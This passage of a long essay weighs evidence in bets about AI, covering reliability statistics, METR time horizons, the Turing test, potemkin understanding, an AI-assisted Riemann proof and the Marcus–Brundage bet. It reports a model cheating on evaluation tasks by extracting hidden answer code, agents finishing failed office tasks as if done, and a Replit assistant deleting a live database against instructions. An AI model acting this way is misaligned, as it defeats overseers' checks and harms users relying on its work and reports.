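| 6.7% | 50% | 50% | practically 0 |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | practically 0 |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | practically 0 |
| 90% | practically 100% | practically 100% | 0.5% |
| 98.6% | practically 100% | practically 100% | about 50% |

The prompts were not equally hard. In January 2024, Edwin Chen's raters accepted 11 of DALL-E 3's 50 images, or 22%. A model with that success rate on every prompt would have won more than 99% of the time, but DALL-E 3 lost because nine of the 11 accepted images were of the cat. The rule was still a test of possibility, but it required some range as well as luck, which made it harder to satisfy than the calculation suggests.

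### What a perfect score shows

The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage uses the word "reliably". One strict definition would require 20 successes in 20 attempts. A system that is right 90% of the time would pass that test about 12% of the time (0.9^20), and one that is right 99% of the time would pass about 82% of the time. To have an even chance of passing, a system would have to be right about 96.6% of the time.

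A pass is weaker evidence than it looks. A system that succeeds about 86% of the time would still get a perfect score on 20 attempts 5% of the time, so after 20 straight successes, a judge can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is above about 86%. By the same calculation, the five pictures that GPT-4o got right on its first try in 2025 showed, with the same confidence, only that its success rate on such prompts was above about 55%.

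*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the usual formula for the uncertainty of a success rate gives zero when every run succeeds, even though the true rate may be below 100%.

Higher standards take many more attempts to test. Showing a success rate above 99% with the same confidence takes 299 successes without a failure, and showing one above 99.9% takes 2,995. A system that is right 99.5% of the time meets the 99% standard but has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 attempts without an error. A judge could instead allow one failure in 473 attempts, which gives the same confidence that the success rate is above 99%.

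Developers rarely publish that many trials. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 39 out of 40 times when asked to cut the loading times of every page of a web app. That puts its success rate on the task above about 89% at 95% confidence. But a model with a true success rate of 97.5% would still fail a 20-out-of-20 test about 40% of the time. Anthropic also chose which task to report, so the result is weak evidence about other tasks.

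### At least once, or every time

Researchers have two measures that correspond to possibility and dependability. As *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines them, pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k estimates the chance that all k succeed. If a system has succeeded in C out of N attempts, the standard estimates are:

- pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)
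- pass^k = (C choose k) / (N choose k)

Here "N choose k" is the number of groups of k attempts one can pick from N. Suppose a system succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts and k is 3. Of the 1,140 possible groups of three, 120 contain no successes and another 120 contain only successes. Its pass@3 is therefore 89% and its pass^3 is 11%, so a proponent and a skeptic can quote very different figures from the same 20 runs.

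In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured this gap on 507 simulated office tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. Each model tried every task 20 times, talking to a simulated customer and using software tools. A program then checked whether the right records, and only those, had changed.

| Model | Average success in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 20 | Tasks solved all 20 times |
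|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

Which model is best depends on which claim is at issue. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, solved the most tasks at least once, but solved only 68 of the 507 every time. GPT-6 Astra solved the fewest tasks in the table at least once, but it was much more predictable, with 231 tasks that it always solved and 147 that it never did. (The last column simply counts tasks. The pass^20 figures that Li and colleagues report are higher for most models, because their formula gives partial credit to a task with, say, 19 successes.)

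Multiplying the average success rate by itself is the wrong way to estimate dependability. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would solve a given task 20 times in a row only 0.03% of the time, yet it did so on almost half of them. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that the shortcut requires independent runs. It also requires tasks of equal difficulty, and these tasks varied a great deal. Because the successes cluster on particular tasks, users can learn which ones they can safely hand over.

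The figures may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Li and colleagues counted technical errors, such as failed connections, against the model, and the AI that played the customer occasionally made claims with no basis in the task.

The gap also appears in programming, where *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that agents' scores fell by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and pass^3. A small gap can also mean that a system fails every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, 11 of 13 agents scored zero on pass^3 for one group of tasks because their failures recurred across attempts.

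### METR's two success levels

METR, a nonprofit research institute that tests what AI agents can do, reports results at two levels of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

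1. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, which are mostly in software, and times them.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The two levels give very different impressions of the same systems. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these figures from a METR report on February and March 2026:

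| Systems | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Best public models | about 12 hours (range 5 to 61 hours) | about 1.5 hours (range 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes) |
| Companies' best internal models | probably 16 hours or more | probably 3 to 4 hours |

That spring, a proponent could truthfully have said that public AI could do a 12-hour task half the time, and a skeptic could have replied that it was dependable only up to an hour and a half, even if that meant only four successes in five. According to METR, the trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar. If that continues, the skeptic's objection to any particular task length will eventually stop applying. The eightfold gap between the two task lengths is three doublings, so a model should manage 80% of the time what a model three doublings earlier managed half the time.

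A model with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks may succeed every time at some and fail every time at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Broken tasks are a serious problem for any test of near-perfect reliability, because if faults in the test make 2% of the tasks impossible, even a flawless system can't score 99%.

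A judge also has to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) found in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

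METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models have been approaching or passing that limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The figures of 12 hours and 1.5 hours should therefore be read as describing early 2026.

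### Whether agents are becoming more reliable

Skeptics who accept that AI's abilities are growing quickly can cite evidence that reliability has lagged behind. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, from which the researchers had excluded 24 tasks that contained errors.

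Drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they divided reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs turn out the same way;
- robustness, or whether the agent copes with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats;
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, or how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm this does.

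Their overall score averages the first three. They kept safety separate because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Over 24 months of releases, the overall score improved only slightly, rising moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. Most handled simulated technical faults well, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently. The newest models were better at judging their overall success rate and broke fewer rules, but on the general tasks they had not become better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

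This is useful evidence for a skeptic, but "reliability" here means something different from the rate of success on repeated tasks. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made their score independent of accuracy. For each task, they measured consistency of outcome as (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails and one that always succeeds both get the maximum score of 1. If a new model succeeds in four of five attempts at a task that the old one always failed, consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36, although the chance of five successes in a row rises from zero to about 33%.

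The formula may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A skeptic can conclude from the study that users still had trouble predicting what an agent would do, but not that agents were failing as often as they had two years earlier.

### When failures matter

Proponents often reply that people make mistakes too. This is a fair answer if a person would otherwise do the job and would make errors about as often, with similar consequences. METR's human times, for example, come mostly from successful attempts, so a "12-hour task" took the experts who succeeded about 12 hours, but not every expert necessarily completed it. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares how steeply success falls for models and for people as tasks get longer. One view in its discussion is that models had basically caught up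 with people on this measure as of Claude Opus 4.5, though the trend was noisy.

The reply is weaker where the existing standard is far above what one person can achieve. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation authority's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Pointing out that pilots make mistakes does not show that a system meets that target. The reply is also weaker when a company uses one model in place of many people. Different clerks tend to make different mistakes, while GPT-6 Astra failed the same 147 office tasks in all 20 attempts at each. An error of that kind would affect every customer with the same problem.

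Another reply is that failures don't matter if someone can catch them. With a perfect check, the relevant measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A system that succeeds 20% of the time has a 98.8% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 20 independent attempts, and the check will find it. This works well for formal proofs, and for software when the tests cover what the user needs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that where progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment. In November, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, "on verifiable tasks".

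An imperfect check can be much less helpful than it sounds. Suppose a check accepts all of the same system's correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it will accept 20 correct ones and eight wrong ones, so only about 71% of the accepted answers are right. Making more attempts produces more accepted answers but does not improve that percentage, and systems that exploit weaknesses in the check lower it further. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

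In office work, failures can be especially hard to spot. Li and colleagues examined almost 80,000 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent changed at least one record and then finished normally, as if it had done the job. A customer who saw only the final message would often have no reason to complain until later. Checks also have to happen before the agent acts if they are to prevent damage. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

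They therefore argue that the required reliability should depend on how much an agent does on its own. A programmer who reviews each suggestion can benefit from an assistant that is right 90% of the time. The same assistant might be unacceptable if it handled refunds unattended. But reviewing takes time, so a higher success rate would help the programmer too.

For a discovery, one success can be enough. An AI would need to prove the Riemann hypothesis only once, because a correct proof stays correct however many attempts came before it. Failed attempts matter only for the time and money spent on them. The same is true of finding a counterexample to a conjecture or a weakness in an encryption system, provided that someone can confirm the result.

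The success still supports only a claim about what is possible. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 open Erdős problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, and each solution was as valuable to mathematicians as it would have been if the model had solved all 68. But someone who gave the model another problem from the benchmark would have had little reason to expect a proof.

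## Whether the challenge meant something deeper

A skeptic may accept that a system had never seen the test, worked without help and succeeds every time, but say that the task was only a way of finding out something else, for example whether the machine understands. The skeptic may have meant this all along or thought of it after losing. They will say much the same thing in either case, so a judge needs another way to tell whether they are clarifying the challenge or changing it.

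### Lakatos and the hidden planets

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos worked on a similar problem. Scientists rarely give up a theory because one observation contradicts it. They keep the central ideas and change some other assumption, and Lakatos thought this was often reasonable. In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and assumed an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position.

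Lakatos called a revision to a theory progressive if it predicts something new and at least some of its predictions come true. A revision that only explains away an observation that contradicts the theory is degenerating. He also imagined a physicist who blames a planet's odd path on an unseen neighbor. When telescopes find nothing, the physicist says a dust cloud is hiding it. When a satellite finds no cloud, the physicist says a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Astronomers can test each excuse, but none leads to a discovery. A skeptic who names a new limit after every AI success, and sees AI pass each one within a year, is in a similar position.

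Lakatos's distinction suggests three questions to put to a skeptic who says that a challenge meant something deeper:

1. Was the deeper claim on record before the result? Nobody can fit a claim to a result that doesn't exist yet.
2. Would the skeptic have counted a failure as evidence? If so, the success has to count against them, at least a little.
3. Does the revised claim name a new result that would refute it? If not, it only protects the old conclusion.

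Lakatos was judging theories, not whether their defenders argue fairly. A skeptic who first mentions understanding after losing has moved the goalposts and should concede, but the new claim may still be worth testing. If the skeptic wrote the same thing ten years earlier, the goalposts haven't moved, but more experiments won't settle the dispute if no possible result would change the skeptic's mind. The earlier statement also has to be the skeptic's own, because somebody has made almost every objection to AI in advance.

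### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the judge that they are the human. If the judge can't reliably tell them apart, the machine passes. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen ran this game with 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes and then said which was the human. Jones and Bergen analyzed 1,023 games.

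In some games, the researchers gave the model the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who is into internet culture, uses slang, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and doesn't pretend to know much. They also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, to check that judges could spot a weak machine. The table shows how often judges took the machine for the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
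|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% |

Judges who were only guessing would pick the machine 50% of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona 73% of the time overall, so they found it more convincing than the real people. Llama's pass is less secure because it depends on Jones and Bergen's rule that a machine is indistinguishable from people if its rate is not significantly below 50%. This rule makes small studies easier to pass. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 passed among the Prolific workers by winning 32 of 76 games, or 42%, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

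Turing's own forecast set a lower threshold. He expected that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, so a machine would need to fool judges only 30% of the time. Across both groups combined, GPT-4.5 and Llama reached that rate without the persona, about 25 years later than he predicted. Among the Prolific workers, ELIZA fell less than three percentage points short.

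Critics reply that fooling a judge was never the point, and many of them can show that they said so long ago. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation. It would pass the test by looking up its answers, so Block concluded that passing does not show intelligence. Anyone who held this view before 2025 is consistent in holding it now. But a critic who used to cite machines' failures at the test as evidence that they couldn't think has to give the pass some weight. Turing gave failures little weight, because he allowed that a machine might think in a way too unlike ours to win the game. He claimed only that this possibility need not worry us if a machine could play the game well.

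The experiment gives the critics some support. The persona raised GPT-4.5's overall rate from 36% to 73%, and it can hardly have made the model more intelligent. Judges made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some chose ELIZA because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen themselves conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence. They also argue that simple tricks can't explain the whole result, since the machine had to seem more human than a real person each time. That argument is doubtful, because a judge who goes by style may well prefer a casual machine to a person who writes stiffly.

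A critic who thinks GPT-4.5 won because the judges were careless can make a new prediction, that experts with more time and a cash incentive would identify it as a machine. Jones and Bergen suggest all three changes. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, made a similar prediction in 2002, when he bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass by 2029, under terms that call for two-hour interviews. Block's objection, however, applies to a conversation of any length, so no version of the game could refute it.

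### When passing a human test shows understanding

Exams raise the same problem as the Turing test, because they rely on signs that are informative about people but may not be informative about models. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) sets out the condition under which such a test would also be informative about a model.

Take a concept such as the haiku. An interpretation of it is a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and c is the correct interpretation. Somebody who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables has a wrong interpretation, but they will go wrong in the same way every time, so a few questions will expose it. Let H be the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set S of questions for which the following holds:

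- if f is in H, and f(x) = c(x) for every x in S, then f = c.

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must understand the concept, because any way a person might misunderstand it would produce at least one wrong answer. The same doesn't follow for a model, which may misunderstand the concept in a way no person would. A model has potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend, if it answers every keystone question correctly but applies the concept incorrectly elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if models can interpret concepts in exactly the ways people can. It would also be enough to meet a weaker condition, that any misunderstanding a model might have would lead it to answer at least one keystone question incorrectly.

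To look for potemkins, they used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly identified the mismatch.

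| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 55% | about 28% |
| Write an example that meets given constraints | 40% | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or doesn't | 40% | 40% |

The columns differ in the first row because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for yes-or-no questions, so that guessing would give a rate of 100%. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, says this makes the numbers confusing and halves all three rates. Halving seems wrong for writing and editing, since the paper describes the doubling only for classification.

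The post's other criticisms are stronger. Students memorize definitions they can't apply, so a definition is a doubtful keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this with a simulation in which models also had to classify several examples correctly to pass. The added requirement improved later performance only modestly. But they didn't give people the same tasks, and offered only examples of mistakes they thought no person who understood the concept would make. Many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one in correct meter. The formal definition is also very strict, because a single wrong answer is enough to make f differ from c.

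A second experiment tested whether models are consistent. When a model wrote an example of a concept and later judged whether the example fitted, it contradicted itself about 11% of the time on average. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. In a broader version, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded their own answers. The grades conflicted with the answers about 31% of the time, which the paper doubles to 62% and calls a lower bound. In one case, Claude correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then rejected that answer, though people also get confused about degrees of cousins.

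These rates are for models from 2025 and earlier, but the argument about keystones doesn't depend on them. That argument also weakens some of the skeptics' own evidence. If models misunderstand things in ways that people don't, a mistake that would show complete ignorance in a person doesn't necessarily show it in a model. It would be inconsistent for a skeptic to reject human standards when a model passes but apply them when it fails.

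The revised claim "the model has only potemkin understanding" is better than "the model doesn't really understand" because researchers can test it by measuring how often a model misapplies a concept it has defined. A model that did so no more often than people who can define the concept would refute the claim. But nobody will know how often people do so until someone tests them on the same tasks.

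### Whether a proof has to give understanding

De Toffoli and Duede make a similar argument about the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026. For most of history, they write, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Mathematicians could pass those ideas on, and others could in principle check the argument without taking anyone's word for it. Many mathematicians regard a formal proof, which spells out every step, as the ideal form of such an argument. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the many formal proofs written by AI may lead mathematicians to a new ideal, which a proof meets only if people can understand it and share its ideas.

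This idea is much older than the Riemann proof, though the introduction to their essay calls it a "radical new definition" of proof, which makes it sound like a plain case of moving the goalposts. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem, that four colors are enough for any map, by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician could survey the whole argument. In 1994 William Thurston, a leading geometer, wrote that the controversy had less to do with doubts about the theorem than with people's wish to understand it. De Toffoli had already treated shareability as part of mathematical justification in a 2021 paper.

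These debates mixed two complaints about computer proofs, that they might be wrong and that they explain too little. Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, shows the difference. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project that produced a fully formal proof in 2014, which removed the remaining doubt but didn't make the argument easier to understand. For the Riemann hypothesis, Lean has dealt with the first complaint from the start, so De Toffoli and Duede's argument depends on the second.

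Mathematicians nevertheless call the results of Appel, Haken and Hales theorems, and anyone who denies that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof should explain why those do. One possible answer is that people designed the older proofs and left only the casework to the computer. In Epoch AI's January 2026 interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt called both older proofs "inhuman proofs". He also said that his job is to understand things, and that AI can't do this for him. But he thought people were wrong to dismiss the four color proof, and that mathematicians should prove things "by any means necessary". His view seems the most sensible, because understanding can be the main aim of mathematics without being a requirement for a proof.

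The second question is harder for the skeptics. If Lean had rejected Alpöge's code, people who doubt AI would surely have taken the failure as evidence that it can't do such mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede can consistently hold that a proof must be both correct and understandable, but the success still shows that a person and an AI together could produce a correct proof for a very hard problem.

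Their standard also suggests that an explanation from which mathematicians learn the main ideas would answer the objection. Work on such an explanation began at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and summarizes it in three steps. Number theory puts an upper limit on certain sums over the primes, analysis shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would break this limit, and a symmetry rules out zeros to the left. Maddmaths!'s *Ipotesi di Riemann* (2026) reported that reconstructions in ordinary language were under way. If number theorists are teaching the proof in a few years, it will be hard to argue that the proof gives people no understanding.

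What a challenge means can also depend on who is using it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that for three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis, more than any other result, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A proof can serve as that warning whether or not anyone understands it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has a different purpose. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules predate AI and that the institute had not decided what to do (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

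### A bet conceded before its terms were met

Litt had also made a challenge to AI, but he dealt with its deeper meaning differently. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, cofounder of the AI company Mechanize, that the best models of March 2030 would not be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt would win $250 if he was right and lose $750 if he was wrong, so the bet was fair if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding.

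Besiroglu (2025) gives the other terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. The AI had to do new research without detailed mathematical guidance, for no more than $100,000 in computing per paper, and Litt would be the judge. In the comments, Litt added that the ability had to be repeatable, although a single result as important as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis should be enough. If the outcome was unclear, he intended to favor Besiroglu.

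By February 2026 Litt expected to lose, according to his statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten open problems. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, an interview with him that month, reports that no AI paper had yet appeared in the *Annals*. Litt agreed that the terms had not been met but expected them to be met very soon.

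Litt also told Be Giant that he had imagined a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which was "definitely not true". The models were doing high-quality work in only a small part of mathematics. In the terms that Mancoridis and colleagues use, he had treated an *Annals* paper as a keystone for research ability. It isn't quite one for people either, since mathematicians specialize, and Litt doubts that anyone else could prove exactly the theorems he does. But he had expected a system that already knew the literature of every field to be less limited. Instead, he said, the models' superhuman strengths made up for human skills that they still lacked.

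Epoch AI had seen a similar mismatch in the scores on its FrontierMath benchmark. The problems are rated for the background knowledge they need, their execution (how long and fussy the solution is), and the creativity they need. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems with higher ratings for background or execution, but its scores did not correlate with the creativity ratings. Litt's explanation was that people who don't know a useful result have to work it out, while a model may remember it. Questions that make people reason can therefore test a model's knowledge instead.

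Litt conceded the bet without changing his view of the deeper question. A less scrupulous skeptic could have used the difference between the two to avoid paying, and Litt had earlier statements to cite. He had written in the comments on Besiroglu's page that the bet was an imperfect stand-in for whether models have an absolute advantage over top mathematicians, and had worried that models might write great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. In January 2026, while he still thought he would probably win, he called the bet "a very poor proxy". He could also defend giving more weight to a failure than to a success. If AI couldn't write top papers in even one area, it couldn't beat mathematicians in all of them, but success in one area wouldn't show that it could beat them in the others.

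His concession is a forecast, however, and doesn't show that AI had done what the terms required. It is unclear whether even the Riemann proof, which came three months later and belongs to number theory, would have met them, because Alpöge had guided Claude for weeks. In January, Litt had also predicted that AI would not "autonomously" solve any of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, in the next ten years. Alpöge's guidance makes it unclear whether the proof disproved that prediction.

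Litt also suggests ways for mathematicians to avoid changing their standards after AI meets them. Once AI has solved a problem, they often decide it was easy, and he admits that this is sometimes true. He and Aaron Landesman solved a 40-year-old problem but didn't publish the solution in the *Annals*, because it turned out not to be very interesting. His remedy is to ask whether he would be excited if a person had written the same proof. He would also like experts to say beforehand which problems they consider hard.

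A year before he conceded, Litt (2025) opened a prediction market to test the broader claim, *AI outperforms humans in all mathematical research areas by 2028?* The question is whether he will believe on July 17, 2028 that publicly available AI does better than human mathematicians in every area of research, including making definitions and conjectures. Such a result would refute the view that AI's mathematical strengths are still narrow. However, the main question is about an absolute advantage over human mathematicians, while the resolution criteria only require AI to outperform "most professional mathematicians (e.g. me)", so a model could meet them in every area and still lose to the best specialists in each.

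## An open bet: ten tasks to be judged at the end of 2027

Litt also helped repair a bet in which he has no stake. In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage bet on whether AI could do ten tasks by the end of 2027. The bet has about a year left, so one can look for likely disputes before either man has a result to defend.

### The terms

If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can do fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both also promised to donate these sums whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charity. At these 10:1 odds, the bet favors Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 91% (20,000/22,000). They said the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and asked readers not to infer Marcus's from them.

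A panel of judges approved by both bettors will decide the bet. The judges have "broad discretion", may consult anyone they like and can take months. Alexander and Vitor named a judge and a reserve for their $100 picture bet, but Marcus and Brundage named no judges in their terms and set no rule for a split panel.

The judges have to decide whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, which the terms suggest is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A task can count even if nobody has built a system for it, perhaps because it has no commercial use. This is fair to Brundage, who shouldn't lose because companies have no reason to work on obituaries, but it may force the judges to rule on systems that don't exist. Demonstrations would be more convincing, but demonstrating all ten tasks at the cost limit would take $10 million of computing, and the bet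 is for $22,000 in donations.

The terms are least precise about how general the AI has to be. Ten completely separate systems don't count, but developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree. One language model with a different scaffold for each task would probably qualify. It is unclear whether three models from three companies would, and the judges may also rule on this.

### The earlier offers to Elon Musk

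In 2022 Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as flexible and dependable as a person, by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet on five tasks that Marcus predicted AI would still be unable to do in 2029: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a long program without bugs, and convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win if AI could do three of the five. Others matched the money, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) repeated the offer at $500,000 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Musk did not accept. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022) looked at the Metaculus forecasts for the five tasks and concluded that Musk would probably have won.

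In June 2024 Marcus added a requirement that a single system do all three tasks. This fits the reason he gave in 2022 for setting the threshold at three, that one or two successes would not show that AI had become general. He marked and dated the addition, and no bet was under way because nobody had accepted his offer.

Musk made a bolder forecast in April 2024, that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it. An investor soon raised the sum, and Marcus told Musk so in an open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. A few days later, Marcus's *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* listed 14 human abilities that he thought were beyond current AI. Half involved physical work such as driving, cleaning and babysitting. Marcus and Brundage left those out of their bet, along with the cooking task from 2022, so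 that it would not depend on advances in hardware. Of the remaining seven, the film task was already on the 2022 list, and the other six became tasks in the bet.

| | Offer to Musk, 2022 | Bet with Brundage, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2029 | End of 2027 |
| Tasks | Films, novels, cooking, long programs, proofs | The same without cooking, plus six more |
| AI must do | 3 of 5 | 8 of 10 |
| Admissible system | Any, until Marcus specified a single system in 2024 | Some tailoring, but not ten separate systems |
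| Cost limit | None | About $1 million and ten person-weeks per task |
| Judge | None named | A panel that both bettors accept |

The new threshold makes the bet much harder to win for someone betting on AI than the 2022 offer was. Four of the ten tasks come from the 2022 list, and three of those would have been enough for Musk to win. In early January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 96% chance of doing more than two of the 2022 tasks before 2030. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance, far below the 91% that his odds imply.

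### What facts can settle

| Task | What facts can settle | Wording open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, answer questions about it | How many answers are right | What counts as following a film whose makers left things unclear |
| Answer questions about new novels | How many answers are right | "reliably" |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Whether the facts have sources | "engaging", "obvious" |
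| Learn a new video game within minutes or hours | How many games, and how fast | "almost any", "the basics" |
| Write legal briefs | Whether the cited cases exist | "cogent, persuasive" |
| Write programs of over 10,000 lines | Length, and results on tests | "reliably", "bug-free" |
| Write books and screenplays (two tasks) | How much people contributed | "little or no human involvement", "Pulitzer-caliber", "Oscar-caliber" |
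| Make scientific discoveries | Whether they are new and correct | "little or no human involvement", "paradigm-shifting", "Nobel-caliber" |
| Convert proofs into checkable form | Whether the code passes and states the right theorem | "arbitrary" |

The task on novels is clearer than it was in 2022, when Alexander had to guess that Marcus meant a book that nobody had discussed in the AI's training data. The 2024 version requires new novels and forbids reviews. *2025 in AI predictions* says that AI could perhaps already pass this task at the end of 2025. Testing an AI with a few hundred questions on a few recent novels would supply most of the missing facts, but the judges would still have to decide what error rate "reliably" allows.

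Some questions about films have no agreed answer. Under Marcus and Brundage's post, a reader mentioned the debate over whether the killer in *No Country for Old Men* murders a woman near the end. One of the bettors replied that a great answer would be "hard to say", with considerations on each side. Another reader disagreed, insisting that the killer did it, because he checks the soles of his shoes as he leaves her house, and that an AI that missed this was certainly not AGI.

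Marcus and Brundage added that the obituaries should match those in the New York Times in length and quality. A fact-checker can find invented facts, but if only "obvious" ones count, an obituary could still pass with a wrong date that only the family would notice.

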